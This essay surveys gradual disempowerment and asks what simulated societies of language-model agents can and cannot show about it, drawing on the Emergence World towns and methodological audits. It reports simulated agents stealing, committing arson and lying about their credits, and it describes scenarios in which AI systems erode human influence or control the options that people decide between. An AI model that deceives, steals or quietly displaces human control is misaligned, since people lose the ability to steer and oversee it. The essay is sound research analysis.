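# What small simulated societies of AI agents can show about gradual disempowerment in the real world

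## What is gradual disempowerment, and why study it in small societies of AI agents?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI replaces the human participation on which these depend. Firms, governments and audiences could each keep making choices that look reasonable at the time and still leave people unable to steer the result. Most earlier accounts of AI catastrophe describe a fairly sudden event in which one system or a coordinated group of systems seizes control, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require such an event. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term and set out the argument at length. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general press, in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

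Over the same period, researchers have been putting groups of AI agents into simulated towns, markets and commons to see what happens. One example is Emergence World, which Angelo (2026) described for Fortune in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. Some of these researchers hope to learn how people could lose influence over a real society. Whether they can learn this from simulations depends largely on what the agents represent.

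### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies and states serve ordinary people as well as they do. People have explicit levers over these systems, through deliberate acts such as voting or choosing what to buy. They also have implicit levers, because the systems depend on them. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and at work, whatever its leaders think of them. An employer has to offer terms that workers will accept, and an order to fire on a crowd works only if soldiers obey it. Customs and ideas spread only through people who find some use or pleasure in them. The implicit levers are easy to overlook because no society has yet existed without them.

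AI weakens both once it does the same work better or more cheaply. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers to face pressure to reduce human involvement in labour markets, government, cultural production and companionship, and they expect those who resist to fall behind. A firm that keeps its human staff faces rivals with lower costs. As wages shrink, people have less influence as customers. A state that draws most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens representation. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than human staff did.

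Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could struggle to stop gradual disempowerment even if they noticed it, because losses in one domain feed losses in the others. Citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position. But companies that profit from replacing people can spend that profit on influencing policy and public opinion, and the resulting laws and attitudes bring them more profit. States may also gain new ways to shape what citizens believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. Eventually, people could permanently lose any serious ability to command resources or affect outcomes, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe.

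In this account, competition causes much of the disempowerment but not all of it, and one co-author has since objected to readers who reduce the argument to competitive pressure. Societies already contain patterns that gain influence even without competitors. A technology can also lead people to act against their own interests, as some drugs do, without giving anyone a competitive edge. Part of the problem would therefore remain even if a treaty or a world government ended competition.

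In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that every feedback loop in the scenario strengthens the drift and none slows it. He expects mobilisation and counter-mobilisation, wide differences between countries, and reactions to what people believe AI will do as well as to what it does. Just as a sound bank can fail because its customers expect it to, the expectation of very powerful AI could provoke conflicts that change the path well before such AI arrives. The objection is somewhat overstated, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they treat it mainly as something that the process weakens. The disagreement is over whether opposition grows faster than people lose the means to make it effective.

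Another objection is that people may not need to be useful to keep their influence. If property rights and constitutions hold, people who own part of an automated economy could keep their say in it without working. The co-author who warned against the purely competitive reading expects these institutions to fail by default, and complains that many existing models assume they will hold.

Gradual disempowerment may begin before AI replaces workers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. Such teams might be more efficient, but their output might express different values from those of people working without AI. Important work would then drift away from human values even if AI had not fully taken over anyone's job.

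There is no agreed way to measure this kind of drift. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, proposes tracking decisive coalitions, which are groups whose members can settle a matter between them. A decisive coalition is minimal if it loses that ability when any one member leaves. In a committee of five that votes by majority, the minimal decisive coalitions are the ten groups of three. If AI systems hold two of the five seats, only one of the ten groups is wholly human. If they hold three, no group is wholly human and one consists entirely of AI systems. Moon and Boudreaux name three ways humans can lose decisive power: fewer people hold decision-making roles, AI systems acquire those roles, or AI systems control which options reach the people who decide. In the third case, a committee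 could lose its power even if all its members remained human. The model's formal end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice.

### What an agent society is made of

In this field, an agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that runs in a loop with memory and tools and chooses its own actions. An agent society is a group of agents that interact over time in a shared environment with rules and resources. The model itself usually stays the same throughout, so whatever an agent learns has to be in the text the model receives at each turn.

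In *TerraLingua* (2026), for instance, every agent receives two texts at each time step. The first describes the environment, the physical rules of the world, and the format of the agent's observations. The second contains its current observations, the messages it has received, its notes from the previous step, and a list of the actions it can take. The agent responds in a fixed format with exactly one action, an optional message, and a new version of its notes. The notes have a length limit, so the agent has to choose what to keep.

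*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society whose agents meet only on three social-media platforms, one for public posts, one for direct messages and one for group workspaces. Each agent has a persona prompt, a fixed text that sets its initial disposition, and a memory in which it chooses what to record. Agents wake when a notification arrives, or after 30 minutes without activity, and may then read, reply, write to memory or stop. Because every exchange builds on the consequences of earlier ones, two runs (complete executions of the simulation) can develop differently under identical settings, so the researchers run whole societies repeatedly. They also copy every agent at scheduled points and test the copies, so that the tests do not affect the ongoing simulation.

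An agent's memory can be more elaborate than a page of notes. In Generative Agents, a 2023 system by Park and colleagues that much later work follows, agents store their experiences in ordinary language, retrieve the relevant ones, draw general reflections from them, and plan using both the experiences and the reflections. *The Energy Society* (2026), a study of cooperation among agents under survival pressure, notes that this design suits open-ended settings.

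The model, prompts, memory and rules can all affect a simulation's results. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single word in a personality description can change how an agent acts and plans. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) kept the agents and their payoffs constant and changed only the rules of exchange, which shifted outcomes by amounts comparable to large differences between model families. Until someone tests these parts separately, a result can be attributed only to their combination.

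### Why researchers turn to simulation

Gradual disempowerment has partial precedents. Machines displaced weavers, and some states have lived on oil revenue with little need for their citizens' taxes. But no society has yet had a substitute for people in work, government and culture all at once. Researchers can't test the process on a real country either, because a trial might take decades, would mean inflicting the harm being studied, and could not be undone if people did lose power. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) describes the general appeal of using agents as flexible proxies for people where real experiments are costly, slow or ethically constrained.

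Later in 2025, one of the *Gradual Disempowerment* authors drew up a list of research projects that includes simulating entire civilizations. Experiments with hundreds of interacting agents had become possible. They could help explain how large numbers of people interact, and interaction among many AI systems will probably be very important itself. The author's questions are mostly about culture and cooperation, such as which ideas spread from agent to agent, what selects them, and how good a group of AIs is at escaping a bad but fairly stable arrangement. The author considers an empirical understanding of such dynamics nearly a precondition for a good future with advanced AI, but thinks much of the useful work for now may be finding out which experiments would be useful.

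Funders also want simulated societies for more immediate safety testing. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, of June 2026, makes testbeds one of four priority areas and lists virtual marketplaces and simulated ecosystems among the examples. The call itself, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, explains that different actors are beginning to release agents onto shared digital infrastructure, where checking each model separately is not enough. The foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds* asks for realistic numbers of agents, behaviour faithful to that of frontier models, safe containment, reproducibility and external validity, which means that a result holds outside the simulation. Researchers should be able to state the conditions under which conclusions from a testbed "should and should not be trusted". This is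 harder than making a testbed realistic, because a simulated market might be a good guide to price-fixing between agents but not to unemployment, and its builders would have to know and explain the difference.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. Such an economy may be built deliberately, for example by researchers for safe experiments, or it may emerge unplanned as people and firms adopt agents. Its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable, depending on how much events on one side can affect the other. An unplanned, fully permeable sandbox economy amounts to AI agents taking part in the existing economy. Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, think the world is heading for something like this unless it changes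 course. They fear contagion, and cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse that many attribute to automated trading programs. Containment is difficult because the boundary's permeability results from many actors' choices, so no single actor can close it.

They also observe that a completely sealed agent economy would be useless, because its trade has value only if agents deal with people and ordinary businesses somewhere. Most experimental societies are close to sealed and intentional in this scheme. That makes them safe to run, but it also removes the contact with people and businesses through which gradual disempowerment would happen. When agents trade in a sealed town, no worker outside loses wages and no government starts getting its revenue from a different source. Researchers who want to see people lose influence inside the town have to include something that represents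 people.

### Agents as people and agents as AI

An agent in a simulation can be a stand-in for a person, such as a voter, shopkeeper or taxpayer, or a specimen of the AI systems being studied. The same run can be used either way, but as evidence for different things. Suppose the agents in a simulated village catch all the fish in a lake. If they are stand-ins, the result is evidence about real villagers only to the extent that the agents behave as villagers would. If they are specimens, the run is a direct observation of what these models did with a shared resource, whether or not they resemble people. But the same models may not do this outside the simulation, where they would have other instructions and answer to real owners.

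*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) argues that researchers should study the models' own social tendencies before using the models to reproduce human patterns, because agents tend to converge on an average persona and lack the variety of a real population.

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, go further and argue that agent societies should be studied in their own right, not as simulations of human society or merely as larger collections of single agents. Their main reason is that groups of agents do things that no one could infer from the individual members. In experiments they cite, populations of agents developed strong collective biases even though the individual agents had none.

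They reserve the word "society" for populations with four properties:

- **Individualized objectives.** Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against those of others or of the whole. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that write software together do not qualify, because all three exist only to serve the common task.
- **Rules and governance.** The agents act under shared constraints on what they may do and see, with some way of handling disputes and violations. Agents that meet through ad hoc channels on the open internet have no such structure.
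- **Autonomy.** The agents themselves make the decisions. Trading algorithms that execute a programmed strategy form, at best, a society of the firms that run them.
- **Scale and complexity.** Many agents interact over a long time and influence one another. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few, and a chatbot that serves billions of people separately has scale but no lasting interaction.

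Lee and colleagues conclude that no valid agent society exists yet. Park and colleagues' agents acted autonomously, but they were few and shared cooperative goals. A later simulation had 10,000 agents, but their goals were still cooperative. Studies of collusion give agents competing profit motives, often in markets with only two sellers. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has many agents, but it is unclear from its public record how far they decide for themselves and how far their users direct them. Most of the literature uses the looser sense of an agent society given earlier, but these strict criteria are still useful for identifying what a given experiment leaves out. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that meeting all four would also have a drawback, because it is harder to isolate the cause of anything that happens in a more complex society.

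In a simulation of gradual disempowerment, the AI systems that displace people can appear as themselves, but the people they displace need stand-ins unless real people take part. Those stand-ins would have to be able to bargain, vote, strike and change their minds about AI, because Jedlička's objection depends on these reactions. A simulation whose citizens cannot resist can't test that objection, because its design already fixes the answer.

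### Three kinds of claim

A simulation run might put AI systems and stand-ins for citizens in a town and end with the citizens having no say over its budget. The weakest conclusion to draw is an existence proof, which shows that this can happen under at least one stated set of conditions. A stronger conclusion is about the mechanism, the chain of causes that led the citizens to lose their say, such as a tax base that no longer included them. The strongest is a trend prediction, a claim about the direction, size or timing of change in the target system, which is the real economy, state or culture that the researchers care about.

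Social scientists were building simulations long before language models existed, and they distinguish seven purposes a model can serve. Prediction means anticipating data the modeller does not yet know, reliably and accurately enough to be useful. Explanation means establishing a possible causal chain from the model's set-up to outcomes that match known data. Description records selected features of one observed case. Theoretical exposition establishes how a set of mechanisms behaves in general, without making claims about the observed world. An illustration makes an idea clear by example, an analogy offers a way of thinking about something else, and a model for social learning represents the shared understanding of the group that built it.

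An existence proof requires little more than an illustration does. The classic example is Thomas Schelling's model of housing, from around 1970. Sharply segregated neighbourhoods formed in the model even though residents wanted only about 30% of their neighbours to be like themselves, which showed that sharp segregation does not require strong prejudice. The model is not evidence of what caused segregation in any actual city, where strong prejudice may well have contributed. A trend prediction is a prediction in the strict sense, and a good fit to data the modeller has already seen is not enough to test it.

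Claims about mechanisms are easier to misjudge because they can fall under two of the seven purposes, theoretical exposition and explanation. If experimenters vary one rule at a time and find that the tax base drives the outcome in their simulated town, they have done theoretical exposition. They have explained something in the real world only if the mechanism is also plausible there and the results match what others have observed. For gradual disempowerment, there is little to match yet because the outcome has not occurred.

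A model that serves one of these purposes needs a separate justification for any other, and usually has to be thoroughly rebuilt. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, shows how easily people confuse the purposes. Its computer model illustrated how delayed feedback between a few variables, including population and natural resources, could end in collapse. The model left out prices and innovation. The report said that its graphs were not exact predictions, but also that the model was developed enough to be of some use to decision-makers. Many readers took the model for a forecast and attacked it as one.

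## What does it prove if an outcome appears in one simulated society?

In spring 2026 the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns with the same rules but different language models. In one town all ten agents died within four days, and in another all ten survived without any recorded crime. The experiment studied how ten agents live together, but two descriptions of it make it sound like a trial of AI in government. Fortune (2026) described each simulation as "governed by a different AI". The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a monitor of AI incidents that does not represent the organisation's official view, treated the collapse as a sign of significant risks in AI governance. The published figures for each town come from a single run.

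### How the five towns worked

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns with more than 40 places, over 120 tools, and live weather and news from New York. Each town had ten agents with the same ten roles, including an explorer, a conflict mediator and a resource strategist. Four towns ran on one model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, Gemini 3 Flash from Google and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI. The fifth had two Claude agents, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini. The team chose these cheaper models to limit the cost of running ten agents for 15 days.

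Each agent starts with three credits. Its energy falls constantly, it dies if its energy reaches zero, and recharging costs credits. To earn more credits, agents regularly present their recent achievements to one another and vote on who deserves a grant. They can also give credits away or steal them.

Any agent can propose a law, a use of shared resources, a new tool, or the creation or removal of an agent. A proposal needs 70% approval, so in a town of ten the proposer has to win over six others. An administrator agent outside the population then carries it out. Agents can therefore die by vote as well as from lack of energy. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary of the study, reports that an agent in the mixed town named Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal.

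The rules forbid theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software gives agents tools for several of these. There is a separate tool for punching another agent, stealing up to ten credits, and setting a building on fire for four hours. Each tool's description calls the act a crime, but nothing else holds the agents to the rules. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a re-implementation of the platform, studies this gap.

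| Town | Survivors | Crimes | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate turnout, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 352 | Highest turnout, close to 55% in favour | 15 |
| Grok | 0 of 10, within four days | 183 | Few proposals, most votes in favour | 0 |
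| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10, within seven days | 2 | Proposals but no votes | 0 |

The two towns that died out had little else in common. The Grok agents fought, stole and burned buildings from the first day, while the GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but failed to do what they needed to survive. The Claude town was less admirable than it looks from its crime count. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a rubber stamp. They also checked agents' statements against the record of credits and confirmed 18 messages in which Claude agents claimed to be poor while holding unspent credits. This was more than in any other town, although the messages came from only a handful of episodes. Lying does not appear among the crimes because it requires no special tool.

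The crime count for the mixed town is uncertain. The company's summary gives 352 crimes, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, and neither explains the difference. Akkil and colleagues ran every town several times and report that each town's general character stayed the same while the numbers varied. They don't say how many runs they did or give figures for the other runs, and they make no statistical claim about which model is better.

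### The same models in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in their own town and in the mixed one. The share of actions that broke a rule fell from 4.6% to 0.4% for Grok agents and from 5.3% to 4.2% for Gemini agents, and it hardly changed for GPT-5-mini agents. Claude agents went from no offences to three in 8,168 actions.

Kade, a Claude agent whose role was to take risks that others avoided, committed all three. A Gemini agent named Flora had been burning down buildings for days, including Kade's home and the library, twice each. On day 10 Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. In the Claude town, the agent with the same name and role committed no offences in 1,826 actions.

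Akkil and colleagues call this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the agents around it. Kade's thefts could equally have been retaliation, since the Claude town had no arsonist to retaliate against. The drop among Grok agents is a much larger change, and a reassuring one. Emergence AI's summary nevertheless emphasises safe agents learning unsafe norms from their peers, though the only evidence for this in the run is one agent's behaviour on one day.

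### The logic of an existence proof

A single run in which an outcome occurs is an existence proof: it shows that there are conditions under which the outcome occurs. It also refutes any claim that the outcome never occurs, however many earlier runs seemed to support that claim.

Kade's thefts count against the idea that agents that are safe alone are safe together. Akkil and colleagues point out that current safety certification relies on a similar idea, because evaluators test models in isolation and use the results to justify deployment. The experiment refutes the inference that agents that commit no crimes among copies of the same model will also commit none in a society of different models. The Grok agents are a counterexample to the opposite inference, that a model that wrecks its own town will behave just as badly in any other. Nobody has shown that Claude agents are safe among themselves.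 They committed no crimes in the reported run, but another run might have included a theft.

An outcome in one simulated society can disprove a universal claim, but the result is only as interesting as the claim. The Gemini town's 683 crimes show that agents with a constitution, a vote and explicit prohibitions don't always keep order, though few people would have claimed that they always do.

An existence proof also doesn't show how often the outcome occurs. Suppose O appears in all of five runs with identical settings. If its true probability were only 55%, it would still appear in all five about one time in twenty. Consistent results make a fluke less likely, but they are compatible with a wide range of probabilities. Even an exact frequency would apply only under conditions C, so estimating how often O happens in the real world would also require knowing how often those conditions arise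 there.

A failure to produce O shows even less, because O might still appear in settings that nobody has tried. For example, no town ended with more than its original ten agents, although residents could vote to create new ones. This is hardly evidence that agent societies cannot grow, because the software may have been the obstacle. The mixed town proposed a new agent, the town hall marked the plan as implemented, and the survivors prepared a welcome, but the newcomer never appeared.

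The conditions C also include everything the researchers wrote into the agents' instructions. For example, the conflict mediator's role description told it to "manufacture productive conflict", and such wording can change the results. A full statement of what happened in the Grok town is therefore that ten agents on this model, with these roles, tools and prices, died out within four days. "Grok destroys societies" leaves out nearly all of these conditions, so the simulation doesn't prove it.

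### How something could happen and how it did

Philosophers of science distinguish between explaining how something could possibly happen and explaining how it actually happened. A cracked pipe is a possible explanation of a flooded cellar. It becomes the actual explanation once a plumber finds the crack and traces the water to it. Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, argues that models provide evidence for both kinds of explanation but are not themselves explanations.

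The standard example is again Schelling's model of segregated housing. Two kinds of coin are placed on an eight-by-eight grid, with some squares left empty. A coin stays where it is if at least a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square that meets this condition, even if this leaves other coins below a third. The moves continue until every coin meets the condition. A coin with eight neighbours needs only three of its own kind, so it can stay where it is outnumbered five to three. The coins still end up in separate clusters, because each departure leaves the coin's old neighbours of the same kind with one fewer like neighbour, which may push some of them below a third and make them move too. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) reports the same result from repeating the exercise on a computer.

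According to *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013), the model influenced local policy in Chicago, which moved away from treating prejudice as the main cause of the city's segregation. If so, officials concluded more than the model could support, because it identifies only one set of conditions sufficient to produce segregation, as *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) points out.

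Showing that a possible explanation is the actual one requires evidence from outside the model. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) offers a checklist for grading how close a simulation comes to showing this. A model counts as a how-possibly model if it has a clear purpose and a falsifiable hypothesis about how its parts produce the outcome. To rank higher, it needs evidence that could in principle have counted against the hypothesis. Schelling's model is only a how-possibly model because its thresholds are abstract numbers rather than, say, results from a survey of residents. Emergence World would probably rank no higher, since Akkil and colleagues present their observations as illustrations rather than causal claims.

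Sugden separates three claims in Schelling's argument: segregation occurs, people have a mild preference against being heavily outnumbered, and this preference tends to cause segregation. Schelling supported the first two with informal observations of real places and used his model only to make the third more believable. A simulation of gradual disempowerment would have fewer such observations to support it, because the outcome has not yet occurred.

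### When a possibility in a model is a possibility in the world

Sugden regards Schelling's grid as an imaginary world that Schelling constructed, rather than a simplified Chicago, and holds that only inductive inference can connect it to the real world. The more credible the imaginary world is as an account of what could have been true, the more confident people can be in that inference. Hoyningen-Huene, in *Sugden on Economic Models*, points out that the inference depends on some significant similarity between the two worlds.

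Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, doubts that a model's credibility shows that its outcome is possible. Sugden compares a credible model to a realistic novel, whose events fit together even though they never happened. But the events of a story can fit together and still be impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, because some people can see the future. The plot is coherent, but it is no evidence that anyone could foresee crimes. Readers reject that possibility because of what they already know about the world, so they rely on background knowledge, not the story's coherence, to tell what is possible.

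Sjölin Wirling then asks which background knowledge could be used to judge whether what a social model shows is possible. The laws of nature rule out too little to settle whether mild preferences could segregate a city of real people, and the social sciences have few reliable laws with which to answer that question. Sjölin Wirling concludes that those who rely on credibility have yet to say what kind of possibility they mean, what knowledge bears on it and how anyone acquires that knowledge.

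The problem is arguably worse for agent societies than for Schelling's coins on a grid. Language models learn from human writing and are very good at producing events that fit together. A simulated town whose residents keep diaries, pass laws and hold grudges resembles a realistic novel, so it can seem credible even if a real town could not develop the same way. Akkil and colleagues found that the agents in the Gemini town sustained elaborate shared stories with no basis in the town's recorded state.

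Claims about the agents themselves, rather than the people they might stand in for, don't require this kind of inference. Kade is a real AI agent, so its thefts prove that the model it runs on can steal under those conditions. Whether the model could also steal in ordinary use depends on whether the relevant conditions could arise there, such as sharing scarce resources with hostile agents and having tools that can harm those agents.

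*How-possibly explanations in economics: anything goes?* also distinguishes epistemic from objective how-possibly explanations. Roughly, an epistemic one is compatible with what people currently know, while an objective one describes something that really could happen. Gradual disempowerment already has an epistemic explanation, because the argument for it is coherent and its critics dispute how likely the outcome is without having shown that it is impossible. A simulation would add something only if it gave reason to think that the process could really occur.

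### What a simulated case of disempowerment would need

The five towns cannot provide such a reason, because they contain no people, and no agent represents a citizen who starts with influence and could lose it. When the Grok town died out, norms broke down among agents, which is a different problem from gradual disempowerment. The Claude town isn't reassuring either, because a society of law-abiding agents that keeps passing sensible rules is compatible with gradual disempowerment. It could even be the end state of that process, an orderly society with no people in charge.

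To provide an existence proof of disempowerment, a simulation would have to start with people, or stand-ins for them, who have real influence. Their votes would have to bind the simulated town, and the town would have to depend on their work or taxes. Otherwise they would have no influence to lose, and the implicit levers central to the hypothesis would be missing from the start.

The researchers would also need a measure of that influence, preferably one chosen before the run. Counting votes would not be enough, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, formal authority could persist after effective influence had disappeared. The researchers could, for example, copy the whole town at intervals, each time changing what the citizens want in one copy and checking whether its budget or laws change as a result. If the budget and laws stop responding, the citizens no longer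 have influence, even if they still vote.

Influence would then have to decline without any agent seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis is slightly looser, requiring only that the loss happen "without any coordinated power-seeking", but a simulation in which no agent seeks power at all would be a clearer test. If an agent schemed to take over the town, the run would be evidence for the older scenario of deliberate AI takeover. Emergence World would fail this requirement even with citizens added, because its prompt lists influence among the four needs that every agent must keep replenishing.

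Finally, the citizens would have to try to regain their influence and fail. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of influence with no realistic means of ever restoring it. Jedlička criticises one gradual scenario because people in it never challenge the AI systems that come to run society, and a simulation with passive citizens would have the same flaw. A finite run can't establish that a loss is permanent, but it can show that the citizens' attempts to reverse it failed during the run.

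Suppose citizens in one simulated society lose their influence even though they keep their votes and property and no AI tries to take that influence from them. This result would refute the claim, which some people defend, that citizens will always keep their influence under those conditions. It would not show that the same loss is likely in any real country.

### Simulations that meet some of these requirements

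The closest case is a small simulation in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025). It places a user, the user's AI assistant and a bystander on a five-by-five grid. The user and the bystander walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block their way. The assistant, which is not a language model, learns by trial and error to help the user. Its training neither rewards nor penalises what happens to the bystander.

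Yang and colleagues measure influence as the mutual information between a person's next three moves and the resulting state of the grid, which is how much the moves determine that state. A person has two bits of influence if four equally likely choices lead to four different states, and none if the assistant has arranged the boxes so that all four lead to the same state. They add up the bystander's influence over an episode with an assistant that acts at random, then subtract the total for an episode with the trained assistant. A positive result counts as disempowerment.

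Yang and colleagues tested 400 random layouts, 100 for each of four versions of the assistant with different abilities. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and training goal. Both extremes came from an assistant that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when its goal was to help the user reach an inferred destination, and in 27% when its goal was to maximise the user's own influence. Yang and colleagues suspect that the destination-seeking assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze it to stop them. Some losses came from neglect. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant did not move the box because doing so would not have helped the user.

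This experiment includes a stand-in that starts with some influence, measures that influence exactly, and produces a loss that nobody intended. But the definition counts any loss, however small, and compares two assistants instead of tracking a decline over time. Since the assistant works for the user, the result is also closer to one person losing out to another than to people in general losing out to AI. The most important limit is that the bystander follows a fixed rule, so it can't adapt or try to recover. Yang and colleagues suggest testing an adaptive bystander next.

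Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, models gradual disempowerment directly, but with equations instead of agents. The central quantity is C, people's capacity to contest and change decisions made by AI. Each year it changes as follows:

C(next year) = C(this year) × (1 − δD − α)

Here D is the share of decisions that institutions delegate to AI, δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, and α is a further loss that applies only when capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With full delegation and no use, capacity shrinks by 17% a year, and less than half is left after four years. In the simulation, institutions pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Slower rates delay it to 40 to 50 years, and faster rates bring it forward to 8 to 12 years.

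Sahoo's equation contains nothing that could raise capacity, so capacity can only fall or stay level, whatever positive values δ and α have. Sahoo takes the shared end point of all three cases as a sign of robustness, but the equation rules out recovery in every case. As an existence proof, the result is valid but shows almost nothing, because the conditions already include the outcome.

Several other simulations include some elements of gradual disempowerment. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons (2026)* puts a dominant agent among four agents that share a resource and finds that survival falls by 64.9% on average, but the inequality exists from the start instead of developing gradually. *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents (2025)* places simulated human workers beside AI agents that become independent producers. It measures total output but not the workers' influence, so the measured result could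 improve even as the workers became irrelevant. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence (2026)* discusses an evolutionary model in which delegating decisions to AI is people's most beneficial choice in the long run. People could plausibly hand over control this way without any AI seeking it, but the model accounts for the benefits of delegating and not the control that people give up.

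In *AIvilization v0 (2026)*, real people steer the agents in a large simulated society. Agents that users steered more often had larger short-term changes in their profiles, so the study measures one form of human influence, but it reports no decline in that influence. No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet all four requirements, but this one may be the easiest to extend. Its researchers could track whether the same amount of steering has less effect as the society develops, and what users do if they notice.

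## How can an effect of the set-up be mistaken for a social effect?

Even if a simulation meets all four requirements and ends with powerless citizens, the cause could be a sentence in the citizens' prompt. Something similar happened in a fake news experiment that Liu and colleagues published in 2024. The prompt reminded the agents that humans often show confirmation bias and instructed them to do the same. The agents passed false stories around and many came to believe them, as people might.

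An outcome is an artefact if it comes from how the researchers built or worded a simulation rather than from the social process they meant to study. Artefacts threaten internal validity, which is whether a result inside the simulation has the cause the researchers claim. They don't invalidate an existence proof, since the prompt is one of the conditions under which the outcome occurred. But finding that agents believed false stories when instructed to be biased is much less interesting than finding that false beliefs spread through a society.

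### Six design faults

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies that use interacting language models to simulate human social behaviour. The studies come from 350 papers that appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. The auditors judged every study against six principles, whose initials spell PIMMUR. They had drawn these principles from a pilot review of 39 papers.

| Principle | What it requires | Example of a breach | Studies that meet it |
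|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have varied backgrounds | Every agent is the same "helpful assistant" | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another | A lone agent reads that ten others chose option A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents keep and revise what they learn | Agents only paraphrase the last message | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Prompts don't push agents towards the result | The prompt asks for confirmation bias | 46.7% |
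| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the experiment tests | The prompt closely follows a famous experiment | 37.7% |
| Realism | Researchers compare results with data on real people | The only comparison is with a mathematical model | 36.1% |

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six principles, and 91.1% clearly broke at least one. The percentages in the table leave out studies that reported too little to judge, so the auditors regard them as upper limits. The first principle is also easy to meet, because a study passes if its agents have any one of six kinds of attribute, such as an occupation or a personality. No simulation of gradual disempowerment could fully meet the last principle yet, because there has been no real case.

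The result for minimal control is less well supported than the others. The auditors could not rerun hundreds of simulations without the suspect sentences, so they used six language models to check the prompts for unnecessary steering. On average, the models flagged 50.6% of prompts for such steering, which the audit's abstract describes as constraints that determined the outcome in advance. But the rate ranged from 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 72% for GPT-5.6 Terra. On 33 simulations, agreement between the models' classifications and human ones averaged 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement arose because the models tended to classify an ordinary personality description as steering. Steering seems to be common, but these figures don't establish that it decided the result in half of all studies.

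### Models that recognise the experiment

A model trained on descriptions of an experiment can predict its expected result. To find out how often this could be a problem, the auditors gave each study's instructions to six recent models and asked them to infer what the simulation was for. In 65.2% of cases, the models correctly named the social phenomenon and described how it works.

The models recognized about 91% of studies on public goods and shared resources and 62% of those on markets, but only 25% of those on open-ended agent societies. Recognition therefore seems less likely to distort results in a simulated town such as Emergence World than in a simulated fishery. However, the audit included only ten studies of open-ended societies, and none of them compared its results with data on real people.

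In the pilot review, older models recognised 50.8% of experiments, and the auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. The comparison is imperfect because the pilot covered far fewer papers and selected them differently. But models with broader knowledge very likely do recognise more experiments.

The same problem occurs with human subjects. The auditors cite a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne in which the expected effect appeared only among people who could say what the experimenter was looking for. Still, a model that can name an experiment when asked may not think about it during a run. To show that recognition changes behaviour, researchers have to hide the experiment's purpose and see whether the result changes.

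### Five experiments run again

The auditors hid the purpose in three of their five reproductions, but in only one of the three did they measure the effect of hiding it separately from the effects of their other changes. They chose studies that had released their full code, made claims about human behaviour, and broke either minimal control or unawareness. Because the five studies are not a random sample, they can't show what share of all published findings are artefacts.

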